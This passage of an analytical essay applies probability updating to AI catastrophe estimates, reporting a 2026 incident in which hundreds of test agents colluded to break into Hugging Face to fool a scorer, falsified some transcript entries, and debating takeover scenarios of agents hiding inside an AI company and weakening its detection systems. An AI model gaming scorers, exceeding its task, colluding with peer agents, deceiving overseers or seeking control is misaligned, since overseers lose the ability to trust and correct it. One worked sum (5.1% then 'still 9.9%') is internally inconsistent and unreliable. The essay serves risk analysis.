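Wallace's estimate starts well below Carlsmith's and ends up twice as high, because Wallace's optimism was mostly about timelines. The superforecasters' estimate hardly changes, since they already expected the systems to be built and doubted the later steps. The gap between Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner shrinks from a factor of 84 to a factor of 24. So one person can be alarmed by the progress since 2021 and another unconcerned, and both may be reasoning correctly from their own estimates.

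### Why division is not enough

Division gives the right answer if someone learns only that the two premises hold at some point before 2070. But someone who sees them hold in 2026 also learns the date. Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty had to cover systems arriving in 2026 as well as in 2065, and he might have given quite different probabilities for the two dates.

Suppose that 8 of his 52 percentage points were for both premises coming true by 2026 and the other 44 for their coming true later. Suppose also that he put the risk of catastrophe at 20% in the early case and 8% in the late one. His total would be

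0.08 × 0.20 + 0.44 × 0.08 = 0.016 + 0.035 = 5.1%

The total is still 9.9%, but that is an average over both cases, so if he learns that the early case is true, he should raise his estimate to 20%. With different invented numbers, he might have considered early arrival safer, and the right answer would then be below 9.9%.

Early arrival could raise or lower the risk. It leaves researchers less time to prepare and more years before 2070 in which something can go wrong, but it may also give people decades of practice with systems too weak to defeat them. How a premise comes true also matters. Aschenbrenner was optimistic about the later premises partly because he expected strategic awareness to come late. If it has come early, that reason is weaker, and dividing by 20% doesn't take this into account. The surprise may also be evidence about a belief that affects several premises, just as the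 candidate's early wins revealed a hidden appeal.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case of what current systems do when things go wrong is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and two outside research groups published their findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, spent six days at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

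OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises and intended each agent to work alone. By mistake, some exercises had no valid solution. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 agents communicated with one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

They attacked Hugging Face chiefly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours they had found a way to produce the answer to any of their exercises, but they believed the scorer would check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check.

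The agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and most joined anyway, partly to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own exercises so that the others could learn something. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that an agent had falsified, though the investigators saw only small trials of this. Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

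OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions about a period ending on 13 July. The investigators didn't examine how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The last question is probably the most important for a threat model. They also couldn't run the main model involved, and they had so many long transcripts that they left much of the reading to AI, mostly to a model that had played a small part in the attack. Readers of the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected to the narrow scope, and one argued that nobody should call a report independent if OpenAI could redact it. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from what the report notes.

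These limits weaken the reassuring findings more than the alarming ones. If the AI reading the transcripts overlooked some deception, for example, deception was more common than the investigators thought. The investigators saw only part of what happened, but that doesn't reduce the number of attackers below 700.

### What the evidence of 2026 does to each premise

The first premise requires capability, planning and strategic awareness. The clearest evidence of capability is in hacking, where recent models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network, though nobody was defending it. On planning, the agents in the July incident ran projects that lasted days and assigned work to one another.

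Strategic awareness is harder to judge. The agents understood that more access would help them, but they were mostly thinking about a scorer, whereas Carlsmith's definition concerns power over people. METR also notes that the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period it studied, and that it is hard to tell how much their teamwork helped. Still, Carlsmith deliberately made the condition easy to meet, and a model that can explain why control over people would be useful has at least some of the understanding he meant. The first premise is very probably true.

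The second premise also looks true. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for one set of tests. The people investigating the agents' misbehavior gave much of the work to other agents, despite describing them as "often-unreliable", and used about $400,000 worth of computing. Slow adoption by some customers, such as the US military, is weak evidence against the premise, which requires only strong incentives to build the systems, because there are plenty of other customers. The remaining doubt is whether the incentives favor agents with real strategic awareness or more limited ones that do the same jobs. A reader who gives the first premise 98% and the second 90% gets a total of 8.7%, not far from the 9.9% for granting both.

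The incident also bears on unsettled premises. In 2023 Hadshar found no published example of misaligned power-seeking in an AI system. The agents in July came close to providing one, since they sought access they weren't meant to have as a means to another goal. Thorstad calls this kind of behavior Goal Pursuit, though it is far from the catastrophic version he thinks Carlsmith's argument needs. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and nobody knows whether they would have gone much further to get one.

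Suppose an incident like this was twice as likely to happen by 2026 if alignment is as difficult as Carlsmith's third premise requires. The odds on that premise then go from 40:60 to 80:60, or 57%, and the total becomes

0.57 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 14%

But Carlsmith also expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings. If the scare makes governments and companies careful enough to lower the chance of disempowerment from 40% to 30%, the total falls back to 10.6%. The same event can make one premise more likely and another less likely, so a person who revises only the premise the news seems to be about will often get the total wrong.

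### Cotra, Steckler and the armed forces

The investigation left Cotra alarmed. In a blog post, she judged that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating by AI agents that was known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months agents will be able to sustain a hidden operation inside an AI company. They could then weaken the systems meant to catch them and recruit newer models, while the company handed them more and more of its work. Eventually they would control the company and the development of future AI. By then governments and militaries might depend completely on such systems, "making it possible to seize hard power".

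Steckler (2026) disputes that last step in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*. He has commanded a military company and was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and other equipment. He writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. The US military has over two million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad, and people operate its equipment, which is mostly offline. The military also changes slowly. Some cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the systems for commanding nuclear forces used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

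If the takeover has to go through an AI company, as in Cotra's story, its probability is

P(takeover) = P(agents control an AI company) × P(takeover | agents control an AI company)

Cotra and Steckler disagree about the second factor. Steckler accepts that agents escaping and hacking companies "warrant serious concern", and he grants for the sake of argument that an AI might want military power. The July incident is mostly evidence about the first factor.

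This helps explain why they react so differently to it. Neither has given numbers for these factors, but suppose both put the first at 10%, while Cotra puts the second at 50% and Steckler at 1%. Their totals are then 5% and 0.1%. If the incident persuades both of them to double the first factor, Cotra's total rises by 5 percentage points, to 10%, and Steckler's by 0.1 points, to 0.2%. "More than halfway to takeover" is therefore misleading, because the last condition may be much less likely than the others.

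Steckler describes the steps to a takeover as "compounding unlikelihood", but he also lists three ways an AI could overcome a military, any of which might be enough. It could take over existing weapons, build its own, or use threats or persuasion to get leaders to order their forces to stand down. His facts about bases and crews are strongest against the first. If the three routes had independent chances of working of 1%, 2% and 5%, the chance that at least one would work would be nearly 8%. So the third route deserves at least as much attention as the first. People might also give up control gradually without any confrontation, as in the first part of Christiano's story. Carlsmith's disempowerment premise would then be true even though no army had lost a battle.

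Steckler adds that rebuilding the military around AI would take a long time, during which the world would become more alert to the danger. This delay is reassuring if people can see what the agents are doing, but if the agents are well hidden, as Cotra fears, it also gives them time to strengthen their position. Studying how quickly armed forces are coming to depend on general-purpose AI, and how likely a company is to notice agents that are trying to stay hidden, would therefore help resolve the dispute. Another break-in would provide much less evidence about Steckler's condition.

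### Looking for events that would change minds

The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried to find such events for a larger group in the follow-up to its tournament. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They read, argued online and joined video calls in which each had to summarize the other's view.

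At the start, the median sceptic put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Even this small convergence owed little to the discussions: of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the response of policymakers and the public to AI risk. (The definition was narrower than Carlsmith's. It covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a future in which AI ruled over a large and prosperous human population wouldn't count.)

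The participants' main task was to find "cruxes", events that might happen by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the long-term risk. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. For each event, participants gave its probability and the risk of catastrophe if it happened, and the researchers calculated the risk if it didn't. Here are some of the median answers, with the concerned group's first and the sceptics' second:

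| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 23% / 0.1% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | 24% / 0.1% |
| AI causes two deadly disasters, the second worse than the first | 5% / 0.25% | 17% / 1.3% | 23% / 0.1% |
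| Respected alignment researchers change their views on the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | 32% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their views on the risk | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 17% / 0.02% |

The first event was one of the best cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning whether it had happened would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

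Part of the reason is that a person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. A sceptic at 0.1% can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. The sceptics gave the METR finding only a 1% chance, but if it happened, their median risk estimate would rise tenfold. An event can therefore be well worth watching for even if it explains little of a disagreement on average. The 5% is also for one event at a time, because nobody asked the participants what they would think if several of these surprises occurred together.

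AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, which both groups had thought unlikely by 2030. By their own answers, this should hardly change either group's estimate of the risk. The sceptics would go from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group would become slightly less worried. In the July break-in, agents gained access to computers they weren't meant to use, which resembles the first event in the table. But METR was investigating an incident and didn't test whether the agents could survive on their own or resist shutdown, so a sceptic who would go to 1% after a clear finding should probably move part of the way towards 1%.

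The row about disasters also shows opposite effects. Disasters would make the sceptics much more worried and the concerned group somewhat less worried, presumably because the world might then take the danger seriously. The concerned group's answer wasn't stable, though. When participants made a quicker forecast on a similar question, the group's estimate of the risk rose to 37% if the disasters happened.

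Events before 2030 explain little of the disagreement, which seems to be more about when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future than about whether powerful AI will arrive. The concerned group's median date for that displacement was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Yet both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. The sceptics also gave a 30% chance of extinction or some other severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, close to the concerned group's 40%.

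Each group also had its own list of conditions. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100. A concerned participant answered that survival "looks conjunctive", meaning that many things would have to go right, much as Soares argues. The concerned group summarized the sceptics' argument correctly, but a commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics had left out the argument about survival when they listed the other side's best arguments. The sceptics also put less trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, although they often justified their own low estimates by saying that extinction would require many steps.

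### Using necessary conditions as warning signs

Events like these are useful mainly for changing estimates. A government may want a simpler rule, such as a list of conditions that should set off an alarm. RAND, an American research organization that works on national security, produced a possible list in its 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by studying nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change.

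They concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible, and that an AI would need four things to do it:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it is doing
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

Without all four, the attempt would fail. But Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI that had all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

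The first item is necessary only for some kinds of catastrophe. The RAND report, in a passage quoted by The Sociable, concludes that extinction isn't plausible in the three scenarios it examined "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". An AI might also kill people as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, the hypothesis Kovarik and colleagues studied. Carlsmith's definition of existential catastrophe doesn't require extinction.

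The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, makes the last point in its reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. Conquerors rarely kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's population. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at its own pace. The comparison makes surrender look too easy, because the Dutch faced an army that had already invaded, and an AI would first need comparable force or a very convincing threat. But it does show why waiting for an AI to have all four capabilities before acting would be a mistake. The AI might become able to manage without people only after it had taken control, when an alarm would be useless.

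Waiting for all four is also risky because evaluators can miss one. Suppose an AI has all four, and evaluators have an independent 80% chance of detecting each. An alarm that requires all four would go off only 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time, while one that requires any two would go off 97% of the time. The second alarm would also give more false warnings, so the response to it should be milder, such as extra testing or a delay in deployment. In practice the detections wouldn't be independent, because the third capability is partly the ability to hide the other three. An AI that was good at it could make all four seem absent. The agents in July were already trying to falsify their own records, though they were mostly trying to fool a machine.

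People can prevent the outcome by reliably denying an AI any one of its necessary conditions. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development, because people would lose its benefits, but he recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most dangerous greenhouse gases and watching more closely for pandemics. All of these measures would make extinction harder to cause, even if nobody could determine an AI's goals.

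Physical control is probably the easiest of the four conditions for governments to observe, and they can refuse to hand it over. Steckler's argument relies on the fact that people still run the equipment. If armed forces start buying weapons that crews can't operate without a general-purpose AI model, that will be a reason to raise his estimate of the danger. Those purchases will be visible well before anyone can determine the AI's goals.
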